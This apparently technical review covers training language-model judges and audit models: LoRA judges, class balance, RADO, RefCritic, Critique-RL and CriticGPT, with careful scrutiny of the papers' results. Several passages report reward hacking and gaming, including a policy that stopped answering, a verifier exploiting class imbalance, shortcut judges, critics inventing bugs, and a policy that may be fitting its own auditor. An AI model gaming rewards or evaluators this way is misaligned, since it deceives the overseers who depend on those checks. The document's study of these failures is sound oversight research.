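One text supposedly derives a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05, because the first premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters through the second premise, as another critique correctly explains. Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9. That critique reaches a defensible conclusion for a false reason, like a judge that rejects a flawed trace but names the wrong step.

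Cooper and colleagues measure judges by weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares critiques of the same text two at a time. If the judge ranks a pair as the expert did, the error is 0. If it reverses the pair, the error is the difference between the expert's ratings, and if it rates the two equally, the error is half that difference. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02. The final figure is an average over pairs and then over texts. On the original dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and GPT-5 had an error of 0.080.

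The researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-16 correction has 160,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

The judge reads a text and a critique and gives a rating without reasoning first. The rating is the expected value over the digits 0 to 9. The researchers chose this approach partly because LMCA contains many ratings but few written reasons, and good reasons take experts much longer to produce. Skipping the reasoning made the untrained Qwen model only slightly less accurate. Its ranking error was 0.1082 when it gave a digit at once and 0.0997 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts.

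The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained for three epochs, or passes through the training data, on each split. One of the training sets had 343 critiques.

**Results.** Training reduced the ranking error on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned at length and had its ratings averaged over three attempts. The trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On one test set, these were the results for critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

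| Author of weak critique | Number | Mean rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Some of this improvement could come from recognizing a writing style. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by marking down any critique that sounds like a language model. The untrained model may also have looked worse because the researchers had used other judges to select model-written critiques that were hard to rate.

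To test whether the judge relied on style, the researchers had it rate paraphrased critiques. The judge kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it had not simply memorized the wording, though it could still rely on a superficial cue that survives paraphrasing. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets.

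Three epochs were too few, so the researchers trained again on one split for twelve epochs. They used only 262 critiques in this run because they set some aside for validation.

| Length of training | Ranking error in English | Ranking error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Longer training cut the English error by more than half and nearly eliminated the gap between the languages. This makes a pure style explanation less likely, but the result comes from a single split.

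The judge may also have learned one person's standards, since Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques now in LMCA. Experts disagree enough that even an ideal judge would not match the ratings perfectly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports the dataset creators' estimate that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85.

### Class balance

The mix of flawed and sound traces in the training set also affects the verdicts. A model that has learned accurate probabilities combines the evidence in a trace with how common flawed traces were in training:

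$$\frac{P(\text{flawed} \mid x)}{P(\text{sound} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{flawed})}{P(x \mid \text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})}.$$

The last factor is 1 in a balanced training set and 3 in one where 75% of traces are flawed. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a trace a 30% chance of being flawed. The same model trained on the 75% set would give that trace a 56% chance and reject it. Training on mostly flawed traces therefore raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, while training on mostly sound traces lowers both.

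*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommendation system, reports this bias towards the majority class in fine-tuned judges. The developers responded by adding examples of the rarer classes from earlier rounds of human labelling.

The same problem occurs when judges are trained by reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues added difficult proofs, most of them invalid, to their verifier's training data. The detection rate rose from 72.1% to 79.8%, but the verifier also rejected more valid proofs. Adding proofs known to be correct lowered the false alarm rate to 18.6%. The reported balanced F1 of 79.1 implies that the detection rate fell to about 77%.

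In extreme cases, a judge can stop distinguishing between traces. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a verifier together. Because most of the solver's early solutions are wrong, the verifier soon rejected everything unless a correction was applied, which makes the detection rate and the false alarm rate both 100%. *StepWiser* (2025) describes the opposite risk. About 70% of the steps in one of its datasets had the label "correct", so a judge could score well by approving nearly everything.

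Developers have several ways to correct an imbalance:

- **Discard examples from the larger class.** *StepWiser* equalizes the two classes this way. *Critique to Verify* also switched to equal numbers after a set with about 75% negative examples led its verifier to exploit the imbalance for reward. Moshkov and colleagues kept only a sample of their failing verdicts, and Tan and colleagues balanced RADO's training data by score.
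- **Give rare examples more weight.** *RL Tango* weights each class by one over the square root of its size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right solution counts three times as much, which reduces the imbalance from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1.
- **Reduce the weight of easy examples.** *DeepPrune* (2025) fine-tunes a judge to predict whether two unfinished traces will reach the same answer, which about 80% of its pairs do. It doubles the number of examples in the smaller class and multiplies the loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at *p* = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one at *p* = 0.3 keeps 49%.

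A training set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs can still be unbalanced within a topic. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that a keyword rule could reach high accuracy on existing proof data. Part of the rule was to reject any proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", which worked because models often write incorrect geometry proofs. A judge trained on such data could learn the same shortcut and reject sound geometry proofs without finding an error.

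The remedy is to balance the classes within each problem, so that the judge cannot infer the verdict from the problem alone. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) uses only problems that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and selects similar numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each.

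## RADO, an audit model followed from data to results

RADO (Reasoning Audit-Driven Optimization) combines a stronger teacher, human corrections, balanced data and SFT. Tan and colleagues built versions for law, finance and biomedicine and used each one to train a policy, so their results cover every step from an audit model's training data to another model's answers.

### Three models and what each one reads

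In RADO, a reward model scores the policy's reasoning, and a separate audit model judges the reward model's evaluation.

| Model | Reads | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | Question | Reasoning trace and answer |
| Reward model | Question, correct answer, trace and the policy's answer | A score of 0 or 1 for the reasoning, another for the answer, then an explanation |
| Audit model | The reward model's scores and explanation | An analysis, then 1 if the evaluation is right or 0 if it contains errors |

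Unlike the reward model, which gives its scores before its explanation, the audit model writes its analysis first, so it can check a claim before reaching a verdict. It can call six numerical functions (the four arithmetic operations, correlation and linear regression) and run web searches, each of which returns the titles and summaries of five results. After training, it called a function on 99.6% of numerical problems and searched the web in 10.2% of cases.

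The printed prompt for RADO's audit model contains the evaluation but no separate copy of the question, the trace or the correct answer, so the model has only the information about them that the evaluation includes. The closest comparable system, the meta-verifier that Shao and colleagues trained, also receives the problem and the proof.

This means the audit model can more easily catch a false statement in an evaluation than an error the evaluation leaves out. Suppose the reward model gives the 16/64 trace full marks and explains only that 16/64 equals 1/4. The audit model can confirm the value by division, but its prompt doesn't mention the cancelled sixes. If the explanation had included the claim that the cancellation was valid, the audit model could have tested that claim and rejected the evaluation.

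### Preparing the reward model and the audit model

Tan and colleagues used 2,000 questions to initialize the reward model and 2,000 to initialize the audit model. The policy answered each question four times. The teacher, DeepSeek-v3.2, then read the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and wrote the two scores and an explanation.

The researchers balanced the data so that each of the four possible pairs of scores made up 25% of it. One of these pairs is flawed reasoning with a right answer, as in the 16/64 trace. Without this balancing, the two scores would probably agree most of the time, and the reward model could learn to copy the answer score into the reasoning score. But half of the right answers in the training set now come with flawed reasoning, which is probably a much larger share than the policy normally produces, so the reward model may reject too many sound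 traces.

Human reviewers corrected about 20% of the samples they validated. They looked for scores that were too lenient, such as one that treated 14.0 as a match for 14.3. They also looked for explanations that forced a wrong derivation to fit the reference answer, which is a risk whenever a teacher can see that answer. The reviewers changed a trace's reasoning score to 0 if it contained garbled text or a language other than English, so the score depends on presentation as well as logic.

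Reviewers also made other repairs to the audit model's examples. They rewrote the 5.8% of samples with a function call that the software could not parse. Only 6.3% of samples needed a web search. Reviewers corrected the 2.8% of retrieved documents that conflicted with the known answer. Another 19.2% of retrievals were unhelpful, so reviewers annotated them to teach the model to ignore irrelevant results. Correcting false documents keeps errors out of the training data, but it gives the audit model less practice in recognizing unreliable sources.

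Both models then learned from the corrected examples by SFT, with seven passes through the data.

### A legal question and a financial one

In one of the paper's examples, a contract clause has the parties give up any claim to punitive, exemplary or statutory damages. The question is whether the clause caps liability, for example through a time limit on claims or a maximum amount, and the dataset's answer is yes.

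1. The policy answered no, because the clause mentions no cap, time limit or maximum.
2. The reward model gave 0 for the reasoning and 0 for the answer. It explained that giving up certain kinds of damages limits liability even without a figure.
3. The audit model restated this argument and searched the web for "waiving damages vs capping liability".
4. The search returned five results. One was about waivers as a form of limited liability and one about clauses that limit liability. The others concerned a gym's waiver forms, caps on punitive damages and rental-car insurance.
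5. The audit model concluded that a waiver is one way to limit liability and approved the evaluation.

The verdict matches the dataset, but the search gives it little support. The summaries are cut off mid-sentence, and none addresses whether a waiver of punitive damages counts as a cap. That depends partly on how the people who labelled the dataset defined a cap, which a general web search is unlikely to settle. The audit model also had to rely on the reward model's description of the clause, because it did not have the original text.

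The paper's financial example shows how this can go wrong. The question asks for the percentage increase in an oil company's asset retirement obligations, from $965 million to $1,102 million. The policy's reasoning section identified the right numbers and formula but stopped before the calculation. The answer section then gave 14.23% instead of 14.197%. The reward model gave both sections 0, citing a miscalculation in the reasoning. The audit model did the calculation, confirmed that 14.23% was wrong, and approved both scores.

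The reward model was instructed to score the reasoning and the answer separately, and the calculation error was only in the answer. A score of 1 for the reasoning and 0 for the answer would fit the instructions better, unless the reasoning counts as incomplete. The audit model repeated the claim that the reasoning contained a calculation error, which it could not have checked without the trace. The calculator gave it better evidence about the number but not about where the mistake was.

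In both examples, the policy's answer is wrong and the audit model approves the evaluation. Neither example shows the audit model rejecting an evaluation or assessing a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

### From audited evaluations to a trained policy

After SFT, Tan and colleagues improved the reward model in two rounds. In each round, the policy answered each question once and the reward model wrote eight evaluations of the answer. Because the evaluations were random samples, some may have been right and others wrong. The audit model judged them, and people reviewed and corrected its judgments. The researchers then used DPO to train the reward model to prefer evaluations that passed the audit over ones that failed, and also updated the audit model.

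The finished reward model trains the policy by GRPO. The reward for a trace is a product of three scores, each 0 or 1:

$$R = s_{\text{format}} \times s_{\text{reasoning}} \times s_{\text{answer}}.$$

The policy writes four traces for each question. On 16/64, they might score as follows:

| Trace | Format | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
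| Cancels the sixes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Divides by 4 and stops at 4/16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Divides by 16 but omits the required answer tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful trace gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training discourages a missing tag as strongly as an invalid step. On a hard question, all four traces may score 0, and then the policy learns nothing from them.

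Because the reward is a product, the reasoning score also affects it only when the answer is right. In the financial example, the mistaken reasoning score would have done no harm, because the wrong answer already made the reward 0. Unlike an answer key alone, RADO can withhold the reward from a trace that reaches the right answer through an error, such as the one that cancels the sixes. If the reward model missed that error, the first two traces would both get an advantage of +1.

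### Accuracy with and without the audit model

Tan and colleagues tested the trained policies on benchmarks in each field. They used nine legal datasets from LegalBench. FinQA requires calculations from company reports, and the stock test requires predicting from five days of tweets whether a share price will rise or fall on the next trading day. PubMedQA consists of research questions with a yes, no or maybe answer, and the medical part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, contains 272 multiple-choice items.

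To find out what the audit model contributed, they also trained the same policy in seven simpler ways, using SFT, DPO or GRPO on the original data, on flawed examples or on both. The table gives the best score from these seven for each benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Untrained policy | Best variant without an audit model | RADO, no tools | RADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 73.86 | 77.33 | 77.20 | 81.11 |
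| MMLU (medicine) | 75.36 | 75.21 | 74.81 | 80.54 |
| PubMedQA | 62.40 | 75.81 | 60.81 | 80.39 |
| FinQA | 66.79 | 76.72 | 74.39 | 81.52 |
| Stock prediction | 51.34 | 51.46 | 50.31 | 52.58 |

RADO scored highest on every benchmark. On all of them except stock prediction, it beat the best simpler variant by 3.8 to 5.3 points. This lead is a better measure of RADO's value than its lead over the untrained policy. The comparison is also somewhat strict, because it uses the best of seven variants, chosen after the results were known.

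RADO's gain depends on the tools. Without them, it did worse than the best variant without an audit model on all five benchmarks, so this study gives no evidence that a tool-free audit model helps. Removing the tools lowered RADO's score most on PubMedQA, from 80.39% to 60.81%. But GRPO with no audit model scored 75.81% there, so most of the 19.58-point gap comes from the tool-free version scoring below GRPO. The tools were available only during auditing, not when the policy was tested.

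The researchers attribute the poor tool-free results to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They don't show traces or training curves in which this happens. *Better Call Reward*, by Sahoo and Shenk, documents reward hacking on LegalBench tasks, where a policy rewarded for superficial features mostly stopped giving answers.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and Liu, 2019) reports that always giving the most common answer scores 55.2% on its benchmark and that a single person scored 78.0%. RADO scores above the human figure, but a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters had already reached 81.0%, according to *BioMedLM* (2024). The untrained policy's 62.40% looks low, because *PubMed Reasoner* (2026) reports 68.08% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen2.5 family, less than a quarter of the policy's size. The set-ups may differ, but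 a weak baseline would make RADO's improvement look larger than it is.

### Rounds of auditing and a weaker teacher

The number of auditing rounds made a large difference at first:

| Benchmark | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 77.28 | 81.11 | 81.23 |
| MMLU (medicine) | 78.21 | 80.54 | 79.91 |
| FinQA | 76.64 | 81.52 | 82.32 |

After one round, RADO only matched the best simpler variants on LegalBench and FinQA. It outperformed them after the second round. A third round changed little, and the researchers settled on two because each round needs more human annotation.

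That annotation also makes the results harder to interpret. People corrected the models' outputs in every round, so the improvement could come from their corrections as well as the audit model's verdicts. As described, none of the seven simpler variants removes only the audit model and keeps the reward model and human corrections. A version with the audit model but no human review would also help separate the two effects.

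In another test, Tan and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-v3.2 with a smaller teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and cut the training set to 1,000 samples. The policy scored 79.75% on LegalBench and 78.92% on MMLU, keeping about 81% and 69%, respectively, of RADO's gain over the untrained policy. This is encouraging for developers who lack a strong teacher or much data, although human corrections may have made up for some of the teacher's mistakes.

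### Problems with the baselines

The untrained policy's MMLU score is 75.36% in the tables on tools, teachers and rounds, but 62.40% in the full table of simpler variants. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since it is identical to the policy's PubMedQA score in the same table. If 75.36% is right, all seven simpler variants did worse than the untrained policy, not better as the full table shows. RADO's gain of 5.18 points over 75.36% is about 14 more right answers out of 272 questions.

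The accompanying text also gives the best simpler variant's PubMedQA score as 73.86%, but the table lists 75.81%. The text puts the lead at more than five points, but it is 4.58 points using the table's scores.

On LegalBench, the untrained policy gave almost no reasoning. Its responses in the legal domain averaged 1.4 tokens, compared with 273 for RADO's policy, which took about 14 times as long. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from writing out reasoning. Earlier work by members of the same group supports this. In *Domaino1s*, Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 2,000 legal examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Without an audit model, the fine-tuned model reached 77.09% on LegalBench, a gain nearly half as large as RADO's. Adding a search over possible reasoning steps raised the score to 78.33%. The untrained policy's scores on all nine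 LegalBench datasets are the same in both papers, so Tan and colleagues probably reused the earlier results.

Every model scores close to chance on stock prediction. RADO scored 52.58%, 1.24 points above the untrained policy. The finance version of Domaino1s scored 51.98% in Chu and colleagues' own test and 49.20% in RADO's comparison, although both tests are described as having the same 7,866 questions. That 2.78-point difference is more than twice RADO's gain. Tweets may also contain too little information to predict the next day's price, in which case better reasoning would not raise accuracy much.

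DeepSeek-v3.2 was the teacher for the reward model, and it also extracted and graded the final answers on the benchmarks. This overlap could favour RADO. It matters little for multiple-choice questions, but FinQA answers can be rounded or written in different ways, and the policy may have learned to give answers in a form that DeepSeek accepts. When the researchers used the audit models to check final answers instead, scores rose by about 2% on all datasets. They don't report whether the additional answers marked correct were right.

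### Scores for the reasoning itself

A policy can improve its answers without improving its reasoning, so the researchers also measured the reasoning with PROOF-Score, introduced by Chu and colleagues. A language model rates a response from 1 to 7 on completeness, safety and factual accuracy, and the score is the average of the three ratings. The score can miss errors, because GPT-4o sometimes gave high scores to clearly argued responses with wrong answers in the earlier study.

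Tan and colleagues used three outside models and their own audit models as judges. They converted the audit models' average verdicts from a 0–1 scale to a 1–7 scale. The table shows RADO's lead over the best competing model in each field. A negative number means that a competitor scored higher.

| Judge | Law | Finance | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
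| DeepSeek-v3.2 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| RADO's audit model | +0.16 | +0.17 | +0.25 |

The paper states that RADO has the highest scores in all three fields, but a competitor scores higher in two of the nine comparisons by outside judges. The outside judges give RADO a small advantage at most, while the audit models give it a larger one. The researchers think the audit models give lower scores because they penalize subtle gaps in logic that general judges miss. The audit models did score every competitor lower than the outside judges did, but they scored RADO's own traces higher than Gemini did in all three fields.

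This pattern has two plausible explanations. RADO's policy may have improved in ways that only a specialized judge can detect, or it may have learned to produce traces that meet the audit model's standards, since those standards shaped its reward. We can't tell from the scores alone which is right. A judge that played no part in training gives better evidence, and by its assessment the reasoning improved only slightly.

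### Agreement with experts

To check the automated scores, the researchers collected 160 traces from eight models on 20 FinQA questions. Three experts with doctoral-level backgrounds in finance rated the traces on the PROOF-Score scale. Their ratings averaged 6.40, and their Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.68. This kappa indicates substantial agreement among the experts, but it doesn't measure their agreement with the audit model.

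The paper compares the automated judges' averages with the experts'. For RADO's finance policy, the audit model's average was 6.35 and the experts' was 6.40. None of the four automated judges differed from the experts' average by more than 0.09. Tan and colleagues conclude that their framework is a reliable proxy for professional judgment.

Similar averages are weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose experts score half the traces 7 and the other half 5, and a judge reverses every score. Both averages are 6, although the judge is wrong about every trace. The outside judges give nearly all the models in the comparison an average above 6, so a judge that gave every trace the same high score would also appear to agree with the experts.

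The experts read only FinQA traces, while the automated figures they are compared with are averages for the whole finance domain, including stock prediction. The paper also gives 6.40 as both the experts' average for the sample of eight models and their score for RADO. In the earlier Domaino1s study, experts rated nearly all the finance models between 0.5 and 1.3 points lower than GPT-4o did, so close agreement on this scale can't be assumed.

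### The missing detection rate

None of the paper's 12 tables gives the audit model's detection rate or false alarm rate. For RADO, these would be the share of faulty evaluations it flags and the share of sound evaluations it wrongly flags, instead of shares of traces. The benchmark results show that the whole system helped the policy, which could have happened with a very accurate audit model or with a mediocre one whose mistakes people corrected.

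The closest figure comes from a manual check of 500 outputs from the trained audit model, in which web searches caused errors in four outputs (0.8%). This figure excludes errors with other causes, such as accepting a false description of the trace. It may also understate the risk of searching. If the 500 outputs were a random sample, only about 51 would have included a search, and four errors among 51 is about 8%.

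The audit model gave the finance policy an average score of 6.35, which converts to an average verdict of 0.89 on the original scale. The same policy's answers were right 67% of the time, averaged over the two finance benchmarks. Some of this difference is legitimate, because a sensible argument about a share price can still lead to a wrong prediction. But the audit model may also be passing many flawed traces. Telling how much each contributes would require labels for individual traces.

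Tan and colleagues probably had the labels they needed to measure the audit model's accuracy on evaluations. Their reviewers decided whether the reward model's evaluation was right and compared their decision with the audit model's verdict. The team could have calculated both rates by counting the disagreements before correcting them.

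## What reinforcement learning adds to supervised fine-tuning

SFT teaches an audit model to write critiques that resemble its training examples, but a critique can resemble a good one without helping anyone fix the error. One test is to give the critique to the policy and see whether its revised answer is better. SFT models have had mixed results on this test. Several groups have therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards a critique or verdict for what it achieves rather than for how closely it resembles an example.

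### Better verdicts, but few better answers

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained audit models for two policies, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each audit model was a copy of its policy, fine-tuned on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model. Each critique contained an analysis, a verdict and suggestions for revision, and the researchers kept only those with correct verdicts. They then tested the audit models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. If the audit model rejected an answer, the policy revised it using the critique.

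| Audit model | Verdict accuracy, Qwen | Final answers right, Qwen | Verdict accuracy, reasoning model | Final answers right, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.4% | – | 49.2% |
| The policy itself, untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| After SFT | 80.6% | 15.0% | 78.9% | 51.4% |

SFT made the verdicts more accurate but hardly changed the answers, and the reasoning model did slightly better with its own untrained critiques. The 80.6% is less impressive than it looks, because only 14.4% of the Qwen policy's answers are right, so a judge that rejected everything would be about 86% accurate on a random sample of them. The 78.9% is better evidence of skill, because about half of the reasoning model's answers are right.

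Tang and colleagues found that some critiques reached the right verdict through shallow or mistaken analysis. Others located the error but gave vague advice or restated the problem.

SFT helped more in *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters as both policy and audit model. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra).

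| Audit model | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | AQuA, 3B | MATH, 7B | GSM8K, 7B | AQuA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| SFT | 44.2 | 69.1 | 46.5 | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 75.9 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 |

On MATH, the SFT audit models added 7.34 points for the smaller policy and 6.10 for the larger one. They may have done better than Tang and colleagues' models because the researchers selected training critiques by whether the policy's revision was correct, and had already trained the policy on 12,000 examples of revising an answer. Part of the gain may also come from the second attempt, which the policy with no audit model didn't get.

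The SFT audit models lowered accuracy on AQuA by 3.54 and 3.94 points, a net loss of nine or ten right answers on the 254-question test set. Poor verdicts are the likely cause, since a policy that relies on them will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The larger model's verdicts were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for approving every answer.

### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

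After SFT, Tang and colleagues trained their audit models by GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The second applies only when the policy's answer is wrong and the audit model rejects it. The policy then writes eight revisions, and $R_{\text{revision}}$ is the share that reach the right answer.

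Suppose the policy simplifies 13/39 to 1/9 by cancelling the threes. With $\lambda = 1$, an audit model that approves the answer gets a reward of 0. If it rejects the answer and only advises "check your work", two of eight revisions might be correct, for a reward of 1.25. If it rejects the answer and explains that 3 is a digit of both numbers, not a common factor, seven of eight might be correct, for a reward of 1.875. Both rejections would get 1 if the reward depended only on the verdict.

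Because the revisions are expensive to sample, the researchers used the verdict reward alone for 600 steps and both rewards for another 300. They also tested a version that kept the verdict reward throughout. These are the Qwen policy's results after one revision:

| Training of the audit model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| SFT, then verdict reward throughout | 21.7% | 19.6% | 53.6% |
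| SFT, then verdict reward, then both rewards | 23.0% | 21.2% | 55.7% |

On AIME 2025, the full method raised the policy's score from 14.4% to 21.2%, or about two more problems out of 30. The verdict reward alone accounts for roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement over SFT on each test. For the reasoning model, adding the revision reward raised the AIME 2025 score from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the scores on the other two tests. The critiques grew much longer during reinforcement learning, from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the Qwen model, so some of the benefit probably comes from more thorough checking.

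A successful revision is imperfect evidence of a good critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) points out that a policy can fix its answer even when the critique is vague, irrelevant or not the reason for the improvement, and adds a separate check that the critique is relevant and useful. A critique could also earn the reward by revealing the answer. Tang and colleagues removed such leaks from their SFT data, but the reward formula doesn't penalize them.

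Like an answer filter, this reward favours a false approval of the 16/64 trace. Approving it earns 1, and rejecting it for cancelling the sixes earns 0.

### Why the verdict needs its own reward

Xi and colleagues first tried rewards that depended only on the policy's answers. One gave 1 for a correct revision. Another subtracted the correctness of the first answer from this, so that only a change from wrong to right earned a positive reward. Both made the audit model too cautious. Its critiques stopped turning right answers into wrong ones but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The two rewards probably had similar effects because, for critiques of the same answer, they differ only by a constant.

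A third reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right and 0 for any wrong revision. This made the audit model revise answers too aggressively, because it lost only 0.2 by spoiling a right answer but 1 by failing to correct a wrong one. With each of the three rewards, the audit model got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

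Critique-RL trains the audit model in two stages. In the first, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and no reward for its advice. In the second, it receives a reward for a correct revision and a smaller one for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model.

The 3B policy's accuracy, averaged over the three datasets, was 7.11 points higher with this audit model than with the SFT one. This model also raised accuracy on AQuA, which the SFT model had lowered. Verdict accuracy on MATH rose from 66.5% to 82.8%. The researchers reported each model's best result during training, so the scores are slightly inflated.

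The gain from each stage depended on the dataset. On AQuA, the first stage alone raised the 3B policy's accuracy from 46.5% to 54.7%, and the second added only two points. On MATH, the first stage added 1.7 points and the second 2.7. This fits the earlier explanation that bad verdicts had spoiled right answers on AQuA, since better verdicts helped most there.

The benefit was much smaller for a stronger policy. When the 7B audit model critiqued Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers to 500 MATH problems, the SFT version raised accuracy from 79.14% to 79.20%, and the Critique-RL version raised it to 80.34%. The Critique-RL version's verdicts were still far more accurate than the SFT version's (89.2% against 80.2%), so a more accurate judge doesn't always lead to much better answers.

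### CriticGPT and the problem of invented bugs

These methods need an answer key. OpenAI had earlier used human preferences to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that criticized code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the process:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
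2. The same contractors ranked several model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
4. They trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for when ranking critiques. Without these bugs, contractors agreed less often and the resulting models did much worse.

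Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. For naturally occurring bugs, two sources report a 63% preference but describe different comparisons. The CriticGPT paper's abstract compares model critiques with human ones, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* compares CriticGPT's with ChatGPT's. None of these comparisons shows what reinforcement learning added, because the researchers didn't test a model fine-tuned on the same critiques.

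A critique that made more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or a bug that didn't exist. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the production version of ChatGPT but could also be less thorough. The researchers added a search that sampled 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + b \times \text{number of passages criticized}.$$

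A larger *b* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did alone, because they could delete its false claims.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem. Judges rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many criticisms, and their benchmark results got worse.

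OpenAI has since moved to reviewers that can search a whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT's methods influenced this work but weren't suitable for practical deployment. They chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. By their reasoning, a comment with probability *p* of being correct is worth making if

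$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,A > 0,$$

where *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *A* the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment on a bug that would cost an hour is worth making if it is at least 21% likely to be correct. For a bug that would cost 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes from outside OpenAI each day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which suggests that many were useful, though some authors may have acted on mistaken ones. Trębacz and colleagues recommend a different balance for a judge that trains a policy, which should catch as many errors as possible even if it raises more false alarms.

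### Skipping SFT altogether

If reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement, SFT may be unnecessary. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. The SFT data included explanations written by GPT, while reinforcement learning used only the preferred choice and a small reward for correct formatting.

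| Training | Average on two judging benchmarks | Average on all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 54.3 |
| SFT (four versions) | 61.9–62.5 | 53.6–54.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (three versions) | 64.5–67.5 | 55.4–56.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.1 | 57.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) barely improved the model's judging, and reinforcement learning alone gave the highest average scores. The researchers also conclude that SFT substantially damaged the model's general abilities, but the results are more mixed. After SFT, the model scored lower on image perception and charts and higher on image and video reasoning.

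They still recommend SFT first for developers who only need a strong judge, but the evidence for this is weak. On one of the two judging benchmarks, one SFT-first model beat the model trained only by reinforcement learning (77.0 against 74.7), but it did worse on the other (57.9 against 61.5).

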